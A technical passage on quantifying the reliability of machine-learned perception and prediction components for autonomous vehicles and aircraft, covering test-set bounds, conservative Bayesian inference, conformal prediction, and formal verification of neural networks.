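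*How Tight Can PAC-Bayes be in the Small Data Regime?* (Foong, Bruinsma and colleagues, 2021) compares PAC-Bayes and test-set bounds on datasets of 30 examples. The study tunes both the learning algorithms and the bounds on 80,000 simple, synthetic one-dimensional classification tasks, so that each method can do as well as possible. The best PAC-Bayes bounds were slightly tighter than the Chernoff test-set bound. The exact binomial test-set bound was tighter than both when the learner trained on 12 examples and kept 18 for testing. But the resulting classifiers had roughly twice the true error of the PAC-Bayes classifiers, which had learned from all 30 examples.

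Foong and colleagues also show why PAC-Bayes bounds have trouble matching test-set bounds. If the posterior equals the prior, meaning nothing has been learned from the data, their general PAC-Bayes theorem can at best give the Chernoff bound. With one mistake in 18 tests and δ = 0.1, the Chernoff bound is 24%, compared with 20% for the exact method.

### The zero-failure rule

If the system makes no mistakes in n tests, the binomial sum has a single term and the exact bound is the p that solves (1 − p)^n = δ. This p is at most ln(1/δ)/n. At 95% confidence, δ = 0.05 and ln(1/δ) is about 3, so the bound is about 3/n. A test plan that allows one failure gives a bound of about 4.7/n, so it needs over 50% more tests to reach the same bound.

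For the FAA's catastrophic failure conditions, the target is about one failure in a billion flight hours. Showing this with 95% confidence would take three billion hours without a failure, or about 342 years for a thousand aircraft flying day and night. The software could not change during that time. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) notes that test evidence has to come from the same version of the software. For learned components, it considers data from earlier versions unlikely to be usable because the models are hard to explain.

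Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, made this argument at NASA about conventional software. Their target was a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ for a ten-hour flight, which means an average of ten billion hours between failures. To expect even one failure, engineers would have to run a single unit for 1.14 million years, or 10,000 units for 114 years. Butler and Finelli then examined the ways engineers had hoped to avoid such long tests.

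One method was to fix bugs as they appeared and extrapolate the improvement. In an earlier experiment on six programs, one program's failure probability per input had fallen from 0.98 to below 0.001 after six bug removals. Butler and Finelli extended the trend and calculated that the program would meet the target after 23 removals. But the 23rd bug would cause failures so rarely that finding it would take an average of 340,000 years. Across the six programs, finding the last bug that had to be removed would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

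Running tests faster than real time helps only if the system receives inputs rarely. If a program receives one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, testing would take about 16 days. A flight-control computer receives at least ten inputs a second, so tests at that speed would run no faster than real time. A pedestrian detector has the same problem. A computer can process recorded pictures faster than a camera takes them, but someone still has to collect and label each picture.

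Several teams can write the program separately and let the versions vote, but how much this helps depends on whether the versions fail independently. If each of three versions fails on one input in a million, and they fail independently, two or more will fail together on about three inputs in a trillion. But John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested 27 separately written versions of one program on a million inputs and found far more simultaneous failures than independence would produce. No feasible test can establish independence at these rates. In one of Butler and Finelli's examples, each version fails once in 100,000 hours and joint failures occur once in ten million hours. A century of testing would probably reveal no joint failures, and engineers who then assumed independence would claim a failure rate over 300 times too low. Neural networks can also fail together, and two trained on similar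 street pictures could easily both perform poorly at dusk.

Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini of City University, London, came to a similar conclusion using Bayesian statistics, in which probabilities describe an assessor's beliefs. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (1993), they derive the chance that a system will survive another t hours after t₀ hours without a failure:

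[(b + t₀) / (b + t₀ + t)]^a

The numbers a and b represent the assessor's prior beliefs. With a = 1 and b close to zero, which assumes very little prior information, the chance that a system runs for a further time t after running for t₀ without failing is t₀/(t₀ + t). A system that has run for a year without failing therefore has only an even chance of running for another year without failing, and 99.9% confidence in the next year would require about a thousand years of failure-free operation.

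Littlewood and Strigini blame a "paucity of evidence" that better statistics can't fix. One remedy they discuss is to design the surrounding system so that the software doesn't need to be so reliable. British nuclear guidance at the time didn't allow anyone to assume a failure probability better than 10⁻⁴ per demand for safety-critical software, which forced designers to add separate protection. In *"Validation of ultra-high dependability…" – 20 years on* (2011), they stood by their message but denied having set any universal numerical limit. How much testing is feasible depends on the system. By then, cheap computing had made very long simulated tests possible, but the main doubt was now whether people could trust the test equipment and the method for deciding which answers were right.

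### Adding prior evidence

The zero-failure rule doesn't use anything engineers know about a system before they test it. Bayesian inference can use this knowledge, but it normally requires a complete prior distribution, which assigns a probability to every possible failure rate. Nobody has enough evidence to specify one fully, and when failures are rare, the result can depend on the details an assessor makes up.

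*Conservative Bayesian inference* requires only a partial description of prior belief. In the version presented in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020), the assessor only has to justify a statement such as "I am 90% confident that the failure rate is at most g", where g is the rate the engineers aimed for. Infinitely many priors are consistent with such a statement. The method finds the one that gives the least confidence, after testing, that the failure rate is within the required limit r.

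Suppose the system has run for n hours without failing and θ is the prior confidence in g. In the worst case, all the belief in good systems sits at g, the highest rate that still meets the goal. The rest sits just above r, where an unacceptable system is hardest to tell from an acceptable one. Bayes' theorem then gives

confidence in r = θ(1 − g)^n / [θ(1 − g)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − r)^n]

With r at one failure in a billion hours and g ten times stricter, the formula gives the following test times for 95% confidence:

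| Prior confidence in g | Failure-free hours needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 5.7 billion |
| 50% | 3.3 billion |
| 90% | 830 million |
| 94% | 210 million |

With a prior confidence of 95%, no testing is needed. At such extreme targets, almost all the assurance has to come from the prior, and even 830 million hours is more than any test programme could run. Zhao and colleagues accept that some targets will remain too high to verify, but the method is more useful for modest ones. For a limit of one failure in 10,000 demands, 90% prior confidence that the system meets a goal ten times stricter reduces the number of failure-free tests needed from about 30,000 to 8,300.

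Zhao and colleagues suggest that the prior for an automated car could come partly from a simple safety subsystem, such as a monitor that stops the car, which engineers can verify by conventional means. The evidence for the prior would be the share of similar systems, verified in a similar way, that later turned out to be free of dangerous faults. The method can also handle tests in which some failures occur, but the assessor then has to state the lowest physically possible failure rate, which isn't zero because tyres burst however good the software is. Without this limit, the worst-case prior could put all good systems at a failure rate of zero, and a single failure would then rule them all out and reduce the confidence to zero.

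According to *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025), different questions about the same system have different worst-case priors, so an assessor can't reuse one pessimistic prior for every conservative assessment. Gaps in the data can also mislead a careful assessor. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) considers a monitor that checks a car's planned manoeuvres and either allows them or intervenes. The monitor can intervene needlessly or fail to intervene when it should. If the log records only that the monitor was wrong, and not in which way, even an attempt to use the log conservatively can produce dangerously optimistic claims.

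Zhao, Banks and colleagues (2020), in *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks*, applied the approach to learned classifiers. They divide a network's error into a part no model could remove, one due to the choice of architecture and one due to imperfect training. Good practice at each stage of development, including formal verification, is meant to give some initial confidence that the last two are small, and failure-free operation then raises that confidence.

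They call the link between development work and error an initial idea, and it is the weakest step. For instance, they suggest that generalisation bounds could help supply the prior, but the confidence level of such a bound is not the probability that a particular network is good. It is also unclear how much a proof about small regions around some pictures should increase confidence that the average error is low.

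### How a valid test bound goes wrong

The mathematics of a test-set bound is hard to get wrong, but a team can easily break its assumptions without noticing.

**Reusing the test set.** A team that tests 1,000 candidate networks on the same pictures and keeps the best has, in effect, trained on the test set. The union bound corrects for this if the team fixes the candidates beforehand and proves each limit at δ/1,000. In the example with 200 mistakes on 10,000 pictures, the exact limit rises from 2.2% to about 2.6%. The correction is larger if each result influences the next design. After 100 rounds in which the team learns only whether to keep a change, it could have ended up with any of 2^100 networks, so Hoeffding's penalty rises from 1.2 to 6 percentage points.

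Measured overfitting is usually much smaller than this worst case. In 2019 Rebecca Roelofs and colleagues studied more than a hundred contests on Kaggle, a site where entrants can repeatedly check their scores on one part of the test data before a final ranking on another part. They found little evidence of substantial overfitting, and results on newly collected test sets for popular image benchmarks support the same conclusion. These findings are reassuring for a classifier with an error of several per cent, but they are weak evidence about a target of one in 10,000, because an effect too small to notice in a contest could still exceed the entire error allowed.

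**Retraining until the test is passed.** Kaindl and Kramer propose collecting more training data whenever the error bound is too high. Suppose a team does this with a fresh test set each time, but none of its networks is good enough. Each test may have a 5% chance of passing a bad network, in which case the chance of at least one false pass over 20 rounds would be 64%. The team can keep this overall chance at or below δ by using a confidence parameter of δ/(i(i + 1)) in round i, because these values add up to no more than δ. By round 20, the zero-failure limit is then about 9/n instead of 3/n.

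Suppose the 10,000 test pictures come from 50 independent drives with 200 frames each. Frames from the same drive can resemble each other, so the team can't count them as independent observations. It can instead treat each drive's error rate as one observation, because Hoeffding's inequality also works for averages between 0 and 1. With n = 50, the penalty is 17 percentage points, and the limit on the true error is 19% instead of 3.2%. This limit assumes nothing about how similar the frames within a drive are, so it is pessimistic if they vary a lot. The team would need more drives to tighten it, because extra frames from the same drives don't increase n.

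Dependence between outcomes also weakens the evidence from failure-free operation. Zhao, Banks and colleagues report a belief that dependence makes a negligible difference when failures are rare, but they want more research. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) gives some reason for caution. In its automated-vehicle example, an assessor who allows for correlated tests can become almost certain of a limit after seeing some failures. If outcomes tend to repeat, a long run of successes may just be one lucky streak, whereas scattered failures show that outcomes do change.

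**Trusting wrong labels.** A test measures how often the network disagrees with the labels. If a share η of the labels is wrong, the true error can exceed the disagreement rate by up to η. Curtis Northcutt and colleagues estimated in 2021 that, on average, at least 3.3% of the labels in ten widely used test sets were wrong. With that share of wrong labels, a limit of 2.2% becomes 5.5%. The network may have learned the labellers' mistakes, which the test would not count as errors.

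Some labels also depend on what would have happened without the monitor. If a monitor makes a car brake and nothing goes wrong, someone has to work out whether the car would have crashed had it not braked. Salako and Muhammad describe how analysts simulate the path the car would have taken, but they leave the resulting uncertainty out of their model.

### Simulating rare failures

Simulation lets engineers create dangerous situations on purpose. *Importance sampling* does this without losing track of how rare the situations really are. If O(x) is the probability of a situation x in service, the engineers choose another distribution Q(x) that makes dangerous situations common, and count each failure with a weight of O(x)/Q(x). The average is still right because

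Σ 1[failure at x]·O(x) = Σ 1[failure at x]·(O(x)/Q(x))·Q(x)

Suppose one trip in a million includes a pedestrian stepping out at dusk on a wet road, and the car fails in half of those trips and no others. The failure probability is 5 in 10 million, so ordinary simulation would produce about one failure per two million runs. If the engineers put this situation into 10% of their runs, 10,000 runs give about 500 failures, each with a weight of 1 in 100,000. The weighted average is 5 in 10 million, with a standard error of about 4% of that value.

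Engineers often don't know in advance which situations are dangerous. The *cross-entropy method* starts with ordinary runs, finds those that came closest to a crash, shifts Q towards them and repeats. Matthew O'Kelly and colleagues used such a method in 2018 to test a complete driving system in simulation, and reported that it produced estimates 2 to 20 times faster than ordinary sampling.

This kind of estimate is not a proved upper limit. In the example, the other 9,000 runs covered everything except the pedestrian at dusk and produced no failures. By the zero-failure rule, this shows only that the car fails in at most about 1 in 3,000 ordinary situations. A strict limit on the total failure rate is therefore hundreds of times higher than the estimate, unless the engineers can show by other means that they have found every kind of failure. If Q hardly ever produces some dangerous situation,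 the estimate will usually be too low, and the engineers will not be able to tell from the simulation results.

These results also describe a simulated car in a simulated world. Salako and Muhammad note that such methods typically require, among other things, validated simulation models. Simulated camera images have to cause the same network errors as real ones, and O(x) has to match conditions on real roads. If pedestrians step out at dusk ten times as often as the engineers assumed, the true failure probability is ten times their estimate, however many simulations they run.

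## Error guarantees for each prediction: conformal methods

A test-set bound gives one error rate for the whole detector, so the car gets the same figure for an easy picture and a hard one. *Conformal prediction* turns each output into a set or interval that contains the right answer with a chosen probability, called the coverage. Vladimir Vovk, Alex Gammerman and Glenn Shafer set out the theory in *Algorithmic Learning in a Random World* (2005). The method works with any trained model, without retraining.

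### Turning past errors into a margin

Suppose a network estimates the distance to the vehicle ahead, and its developers want intervals that contain the true distance 90% of the time. The allowed miss rate, α, is then 10%. The common "split" version of the method has three steps.

1. The team collects n examples that played no part in training, called the *calibration set*, and gives each one a *score* that is higher for worse predictions. Here the score is the size of the error in metres.
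2. They sort the scores and take the one in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. Call it q.
3. For each new picture, they output every answer whose score would be at most q.

With 99 calibration errors, the position is 100 × 0.9 = 90. If the 90th smallest error is 2.1 metres and the network estimates a distance of 40 metres, the interval runs from 37.9 to 42.1 metres. For a classifier, the score could be one minus the probability the network gives the right class. The output is then a set of classes, such as "pedestrian or cyclist".

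### Why the margin is wide enough

The proof needs a slightly weaker assumption than independent draws from one distribution. Examples are *exchangeable* if every order in which they could have arrived is equally probable. Independent draws have this property, and so do cards from a shuffled deck, although each card affects which ones are left. If the calibration examples and the new example are exchangeable, then

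P(the set contains the right answer) ≥ 1 − α

*Socio-Conformal Calibration in Complex Survey Data* (2026) gives the standard proof. If all n + 1 scores are sorted, including the new one, then by exchangeability the new score is equally likely to land in any of the n + 1 positions. The set contains the right answer if the new score is at most q, meaning it lands in one of the first (n + 1)(1 − α) positions, rounded up. This has probability at least 1 − α. In the distance example, the probability is 90 out of 100.

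If no two scores are equal, the coverage is also at most 1 − α + 1/(n + 1), according to *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021). The proof doesn't depend on how good the network is, so a poor network's intervals are still valid, but wide.

Strict targets require a lot of calibration data. If the position in step 2 is greater than n, the only valid margin is infinite. A finite margin therefore requires at least 99 calibration examples for a 99% target, and about ten million for a miss rate of one in ten million.

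### What the 90% averages over

The 90% is an average over calibration sets as well as new pictures, but a team normally has only one calibration set. With 99 calibration errors, nearly half of all possible sets give a true coverage below 90%, and one in 20 gives less than about 85%. With 999 errors, one in 20 gives less than about 88%. A team can allow for this by adding a confidence parameter δ for the draw of the calibration set, as *Who Moved My Distribution?* (Binny and Dixit, 2025) did for simulated vehicles.

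The 90% is also an average over all kinds of input, which is why statisticians call it *marginal* coverage. Suppose 80% of the pictures are taken in daytime, when the margin of 2.1 metres is wide enough 97% of the time, and 20% are taken at night, when it is wide enough 62% of the time. Overall coverage is then 0.8 × 97% + 0.2 × 62% = 90%.

*Conditional* coverage would mean that, for every particular input, the interval has a 90% chance of containing the right answer. Jing Lei and Larry Wasserman proved in 2014 that no useful method can guarantee this for every possible distribution when inputs vary continuously. Any method that did would have to output intervals of infinite average length at almost every input. This is because a calibration set almost never contains a given input, or even anything within a tiny distance of it. The right answers that close to the input could therefore be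 different without affecting the calibration data, and the interval would have to cover those answers too.

A weaker guarantee that covers groups of inputs doesn't help much unless the team specifies the groups. Rina Foygel Barber and colleagues showed in 2021 that guaranteeing 90% coverage in every possible group that makes up at least 5% of inputs requires prediction sets about as large as guaranteeing 99.5% coverage overall.

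Teams can, however, list the groups that matter and calibrate each one separately. With 99 daytime errors and 99 night errors, each group's margin is its 90th smallest error, perhaps 1.4 metres by day and 4.5 metres at night, and the 90% guarantee holds for both groups. The car has to know which group a picture belongs to. A picture of a child at night belongs to two groups, and using the wider margin keeps both guarantees valid. In 2023, Isaac Gibbs, John Cherian and Emmanuel Candès proposed a less conservative method, which fits a term for each group and adds the terms that apply to get the margin.

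### Boxes around road users and runways

An object detector draws a box around each object, and any of the four sides can be misplaced. *Probabilistic Object Detection with Conformal Prediction* (Ries, Sbeyti and colleagues, 2026) calibrates each side to a 10% miss rate. By the union bound, this guarantees that at least 60% of the enlarged boxes contain the whole object. On three sets of driving images, 69% to 75% did, because errors on different sides tend to occur together.

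They measured tightness by the area that the enlarged and true boxes share, divided by the total area the two cover. With the same margin for every box, this overlap averaged 75% on KITTI, a standard driving data set, but only 43% on the larger and more varied BDD. Scaling each margin by the network's estimate of its uncertainty raised the overlap to 80% and 46%. Stricter targets made the boxes looser. In a version that also predicted a set of possible classes for each object, halving the miss rate per side raised coverage on KITTI from 77% to 88% but lowered the overlap from 68% to 59% with fixed margins.

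Ries and colleagues included the third data set, CODA, to test the method under distribution shift, because the detector had been trained on BDD. The guarantee held because they also took the calibration examples from CODA, which made them exchangeable with the test examples. A car that enters an unfamiliar city has only its old calibration set, which may not be exchangeable with the new scenes, so the guarantee may not hold there.

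*Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP* (Zouzou, Andéol and colleagues, 2025) applies conformal prediction to a camera system for landing aircraft. The system crops the picture to the detected runway, then uses the runway's corners to work out the aircraft's position, so a crop that cuts off a corner can cause an error in that position. The original detectors' boxes overlapped the runways very well but hardly ever contained them completely. When margins were added to meet a 70% target, the boxes contained the whole runway in 74% to 77% of cases, and the average margin was only 7 to 12 pixels a side. However, a 70% target still allows the system to cut off part of the runway in three pictures out of ten.

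### Regions around moving vehicles

Planning also requires predictions of where other vehicles will be, which can be quite precise on motorways. *Uncertainty-Aware Optimization for Physics-Aware Highway Trajectory Prediction* (2026) used drone recordings from six German motorway sites, with 685 calibration examples and 2,747 test examples, to predict positions up to five seconds ahead. With a 95% coverage target, two versions of the network achieved 95.4% and 95.7%, with mean interval widths of 2.1 and 2.6 metres. But the target applies to each moment separately, so if a planner checks five moments, the guarantee for all five together could be as low as 75%.

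Prediction regions can achieve their target coverage and still be too large to be useful. *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) tested a crude predictor, which assumes every vehicle will keep its current speed and direction, on 49,787 recorded trajectories with a 90% coverage target. In one example, the predictor completely missed a vehicle's turn. The region still contained the true path, but only because its radius grew from about 1 metre after half a second to 27 metres after six seconds.

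In *Scenario-aware Uncertainty Quantification for Trajectory Prediction with Statistical Guarantees*, Shu, Xu and colleagues (2025) used a modern neural network and calibrated it separately for each driving scenario. Their coverage figures are for the whole eight-second path. The table gives the average area of the prediction regions, with the achieved coverage in brackets.

| Scenario | 80% target | 90% target | 95% target |
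|---|---|---|---|
| Normal driving | 29 m² (91%) | 96 m² (97%) | 529 m² (99%) |
| Lane change | 69 m² (83%) | 233 m² (88%) | 657 m² (94%) |
| Intersection | 303 m² (83%) | 691 m² (92%) | 1,313 m² (96%) |

At intersections, the 95% regions average about the size of five tennis courts. For lane changes, the regions contained the true path slightly less often than the two stricter targets required. The figures also make the method look better than it is, because the network predicts several possible paths for each vehicle, and Shu and colleagues count a success if the region around any one of them contains the true path. A cautious planner would have to avoid the regions around all of them.

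### Planning around the regions

A planner can use a conformal region by keeping the car further away from other vehicles. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (2025) describes the usual method. The score is the largest prediction error at any moment of a trajectory, so a single margin q covers the whole trajectory. If the car must stay at least 2 metres from another vehicle and q is 1.5 metres, the planner keeps it at least 3.5 metres from that vehicle's predicted position. With a 90% target, the car stays at least 2 metres from the vehicle throughout at least 90% of trajectories, provided that the planner can always find a path that satisfies the constraint.

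If the margins are too wide, there may be no path that satisfies the constraint. The car can then stop and wait, which is safe in many places but makes it useless as transport. It can also break the constraint and lose the guarantee.

This kind of failure occurred in Binny and Dixit's simulations, where two vehicles had to cross each other's paths. Without conformal margins, they collided in 43% of 200 trials. Margins calibrated once, in advance, eliminated the collisions, but the car reached its goal in only 90.5% of trials because the vehicles sometimes deadlocked. The margins were far wider than necessary, since the other vehicle left its region in only 0.3% of predictions and the limit was 15%.

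The calibration data came from a car that drove without margins. Once margins made the car more cautious, the other vehicle reacted differently, so the old data were no longer exchangeable with the new. In a test with three vehicles that all used margins, the same effect made the regions so small that vehicles left them in 40% of predictions, although the limit was 10%. Binny and Dixit therefore alternated between driving and recalibrating. When they also retrained the predictor each time, the miss rate fell to 7%, there were no collisions, and the car succeeded in 97% of trials. Their proof that this process converges assumes that the margins and the vehicles' behaviour don't change too strongly in response to each other. Without retraining, the margins started to change again when the process ran longer.

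External changes need a different adjustment. In *When Environments Shift*, Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) add a margin based on how far the new distribution of errors could be from the old one. In a simulated two-lane corridor, this kept coverage at the 90% target under ten sets of changed conditions. The guarantee holds only if the real change is no larger than the margin allows for, and estimating the size of the change generally requires some data from the new conditions or similar ones.

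### Limiting the share of missed objects

The box guarantees above apply only to objects that the detector found. Ries and colleagues, for example, calculate coverage over predicted boxes, so a pedestrian without a box doesn't count as a miss. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that some methods account for missed objects by enlarging the other boxes to cover them. But this can't work on a picture with no boxes, and in a study of railway signals it made the target unattainable for two of three detectors. The alternative is to calibrate the confidence threshold at which the detector reports an object.

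*Conformal risk control*, developed by Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues, makes this possible. It limits the average of any loss that can only fall as the output grows, such as the share of pedestrians in a picture that the detector misses. *Conditional Conformal Risk Adaptation* (2025) describes the rule for image segmentation, where the threshold applies to pixels. For a detector, the team would choose the highest threshold at which

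(sum of the n calibration losses + B) / (n + 1) ≤ α

B is the largest possible loss, which is 1 here. With 99 calibration pictures and α = 5%, the calibration losses may add up to at most 4, an average of about 4%. Adding B treats the new picture as if the detector missed everyone in it. If the team knew the new picture's real loss and used that instead of B, the threshold would be the same or higher. By exchangeability, the expected loss on the new picture at that threshold would be at most α. Using B gives the same or a lower threshold, which can't increase the expected loss.

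The guarantee limits only the average loss, and an average loss of 5% could mean that the detector misses every pedestrian in one picture out of 20. The average also gives each picture equal weight, so missing one person in a crowd of 20 counts for much less than missing one person alone. The guarantee puts no limit on false alarms, which generally become more common as the threshold falls.

The choice of loss also matters. In the first step of *Conformal Object Detection by Sequential Risk Control* (2025), one possible loss is zero whenever the detector keeps at least as many boxes as there are objects. If the detector misses a pedestrian but draws a box around a litter bin, this loss is still zero, so the method needs a later step to check where the boxes are.

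### Predictions that follow one another

Successive camera frames are not exchangeable, because their order matters. One solution, as with test-set bounds, is to treat each drive as a single example. *Barrier Function Conformal Safety Clearance Certification with CVaR for Driving Trajectory Selection* (2026) does this with 300 recorded drives from Boston, Pittsburgh and Singapore, using one moment from each drive and half the drives for calibration. This keeps the full guarantee but leaves far fewer examples, and with 150 calibration drives, no target above 99.3% is possible.

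Another solution is to accept a weaker guarantee. *Split Conformal Prediction and Non-Exchangeable Data* (2022) applies the ordinary algorithm to data that are not exchangeable and lowers the guaranteed coverage from 1 − α to 1 − α − η. The penalty η can be small if the dependence between examples fades quickly over time, but the team has to justify that assumption.

*Adaptive conformal inference*, which Gibbs and Candès introduced in 2021, needs no assumption about the data. It adjusts the working miss rate α_t after each prediction:

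α_(t+1) = α_t + γ(α − miss_t)

Here miss_t is 1 if the last interval missed the right answer and 0 otherwise, and γ sets the size of the adjustment. The next interval widens after a miss and narrows slightly after a success. With α = 10%, γ = 0.01 and a starting value of 10%, the share of misses over 10,000 predictions is certain to be within about 0.9 percentage points of 10%, even if conditions change completely.

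However, the 10% miss rate is an average over time. A system would also miss 10% of the time if it output infinitely wide intervals nine times out of ten and empty ones otherwise. The misses can cluster at junctions, where they do the most harm. Rahaman and colleagues object to adaptive methods because a planner needs protection at each moment.

The adjustment also requires the correct answer soon after each prediction. This is feasible for trajectories, because the car's sensors can usually record another vehicle's actual path over the next few seconds, but much harder for missed pedestrians, because the car may never detect them.

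## Proofs about the network itself: formal verification and robustness certificates

Unlike test-set bounds and conformal margins, formal verification does not depend on a sample that represents the inputs the system meets in use. A *verifier* is a program that takes a trained network, a region of inputs and a condition on the output, and tries to prove that the condition holds for every input in the region. For the pedestrian detector, the region could be every picture that differs from a given one by at most two brightness levels per pixel, and the condition could be that "pedestrian" scores higher than "no pedestrian".

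The verifier finds a proof, finds a counterexample or runs out of time. It is *sound* if it never reports a proof of a false property. It is *complete* if, given enough time, it always finds a proof or a counterexample.

### Following intervals through a network

Most of the networks that researchers verify consist of ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Consider a tiny network whose only input, x, is a change in brightness between −1 and 1. Two ReLU units compute h₁ = ReLU(x) and h₂ = ReLU(−x), and the network's score is

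s = 1.5 − h₁ − h₂

A positive score means "pedestrian". *Interval bound propagation* calculates the range of each unit from the ranges of its inputs. Both x and −x lie between −1 and 1, so h₁ and h₂ each lie between 0 and 1. The score is therefore at least 1.5 − 1 − 1 = −0.5 and at most 1.5. Because the lower limit is negative, the method can't prove that the answer is always "pedestrian".

In fact the score never falls below 0.5. To reach the limit of −0.5, both units would have to output 1 at once, but h₁ does so only at x = 1 and h₂ only at x = −1. The intervals are correct but loose, because they are computed as if the two units could vary independently, although both depend on the same x. In a deep network, this looseness builds up from layer to layer.

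*Branch and bound* removes it by splitting the problem into cases and bounding each one separately:

| Range of x | h₁ | h₂ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | −0.5 to 1.5 |
| −1 to 0 | 0 | 0 to 1 | 0.5 to 1.5 |
| 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 | 0.5 to 1.5 |

The two halves cover every x, and the score is positive in both, so the property is proved. Within each half, every ReLU is either always on or always off, so the network is a linear formula whose extremes are easy to compute. If either half were still undecided, the verifier would split it again.

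Better bounds reduce the number of splits. If a ReLU's input z lies between a negative number l and a positive number u, its output is at most u(z − l)/(u − l), which is a straight line in z. In the example, h₁ is at most (x + 1)/2 and h₂ is at most (1 − x)/2. Adding these bounds cancels x, so h₁ + h₂ is at most 1 and the score is at least 0.5 without any splitting. In larger networks the straight-line bounds are also somewhat loose, so the leading tools combine them with branch and bound.

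Wang, Gu and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Robust Deep Neural Networks*, compared a fast method that uses such lines with an exact one. The fast method could handle networks with a few thousand units on a laptop, but the exact one could take hours. On nearly 200 trained networks, the fast method's output ranges were usually not much wider than the exact ones, but occasionally they were far too wide. The fast method was quick enough that they also used it during training, to penalise networks whose output changed too much when the input changed slightly.

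### Why some proofs take too long

A verifier that has to consider both states of n ReLU units may have to check up to 2ⁿ cases, or about 10⁹⁰ for 300 units. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues proved that deciding whether a ReLU network has a counterexample in a region is NP-complete. A method that decided this quickly for every network would also quickly solve a large family of hard problems.

One of these is 3-SAT, which asks whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of conditions such as "a or b or not c". A ReLU unit can output 0 if a given condition holds and 1 if it fails. Other units can detect inputs that are neither 0 (false) nor 1 (true). An input that satisfies every condition and triggers none of these detectors is therefore a solution to the 3-SAT problem.

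*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a set of 100 test problems built this way, with up to 100 variables each. Four tools solved them all within the time limits. NP-completeness concerns the worst case, and many networks are much easier to verify.

### From ACAS Xu to the 2026 competition

Katz and colleagues built Reluplex, which extended the simplex algorithm, a method for solving linear constraints, to networks with ReLU units. Earlier general-purpose solvers could verify only very small networks with a single hidden layer. Reluplex could verify prototype networks for ACAS Xu, the collision-avoidance system for drones.

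The ACAS Xu set has 45 networks, each with 300 ReLU units in six layers. Their five inputs describe the positions and speeds of two aircraft, and their five outputs are scores for possible advisories. One of the ten properties requires that the network not output "clear of conflict" when an intruder is straight ahead and approaching. Because the inputs are physical quantities, such a property covers a range of real encounters rather than only inputs close to one example. The original proofs took from seconds to days, and some never finished.

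These networks are now among the easier problems in the annual verification competition. In 2026, three tools solved all 186 combinations of network and property within the limit of 116 seconds for each combination. They proved that the property held in 139 and found counterexamples in the other 47.

The competition's main track had 24 benchmarks, 467 networks and 3,373 problems. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of them, or 94%. Vibecheck, which came second, solved 3,108. Its developers created it in two months using Claude Code, an AI coding agent. The winner's results varied widely between benchmarks:

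| Benchmark | Parameters per network | Proved | Counterexample found | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu collision avoidance | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Remaining life of aircraft parts | 60,000–262,000 | 45 | 17 | 0 |
| Vision transformers, small photographs | 68,000–76,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic signs | 0.9–1.8 million | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Small photographs, 100 classes | 2.5–3.8 million | 127 | 33 | 40 |
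| Large photographs (VGG-16) | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |

"Solved" includes finding that a property is false, which happened in 37% of the problems that α,β-CROWN solved. The winner's overall share of problems solved falls to 91% without one benchmark of 1,080 problems about sentence classifiers with only about 4,000 parameters. Some designers had removed the easiest pictures from their benchmarks, so the results don't show what share of ordinary pictures a tool could handle.

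The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. The tool proved every property of VGG-16, which has 138 million parameters, but failed on over a third of the problems for vision transformers about two thousand times smaller. The architecture and the size of the input region also matter. No tool proved any property of the traffic-sign networks, which store most of their weights as plus or minus one.

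The closest network to a pedestrian detector was a reduced version of the YOLO object detector, which takes pictures of 52 by 52 pixels. α,β-CROWN proved 66 of its 72 properties. These properties required only that at least one box still identify the same object, so proving them doesn't guarantee that the box is in the right place.

### What provable networks give up

*Certified accuracy* is the share of test pictures that a network classifies correctly and for which a verifier also proves that the answer is stable. Developers can raise it by training the network to be easy to verify. Konstantin Kaulen, of RWTH Aachen University, supplied six networks trained in this way for the 2026 competition. Three of them show the cost of this approach:

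| Pictures | Allowed change per pixel value | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 10 classes | 2 of 255 levels | 84% | 66% |
| CIFAR-10, 10 classes | 8 of 255 levels | 57% | 35% |
| TinyImageNet, 200 classes | 1 of 255 levels | 41% | 28% |

Ordinary networks exceed 95% accuracy on CIFAR-10, but the network trained to withstand changes of eight levels misclassifies 43% of the unaltered pictures. Its training made it more stable but much less accurate. Verification remains slow even for such networks. Across all six networks, 5% of 60,000 attempts had not finished after 1,000 seconds.

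Certified accuracy is also measured on test pictures, so a claim about new pictures needs a test-set bound as well.

### Randomised smoothing

*Randomised smoothing* treats the network as a black box, so it works for networks of any size. Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter published the standard version in 2019. The system adds random noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value, classifies many noisy copies of the picture and answers with the most common class. If a noisy copy is classified as "pedestrian" with probability at least p, and p is above one half, the majority answer can't change within a distance of

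R = σ·Φ⁻¹(p)

Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. It is 0 for p = 0.5, about 1 for p = 0.84 and about 2.3 for p = 0.99. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, the radius is about 1.2. The radius is a Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the pixel values, where black is 0 and white is 1.

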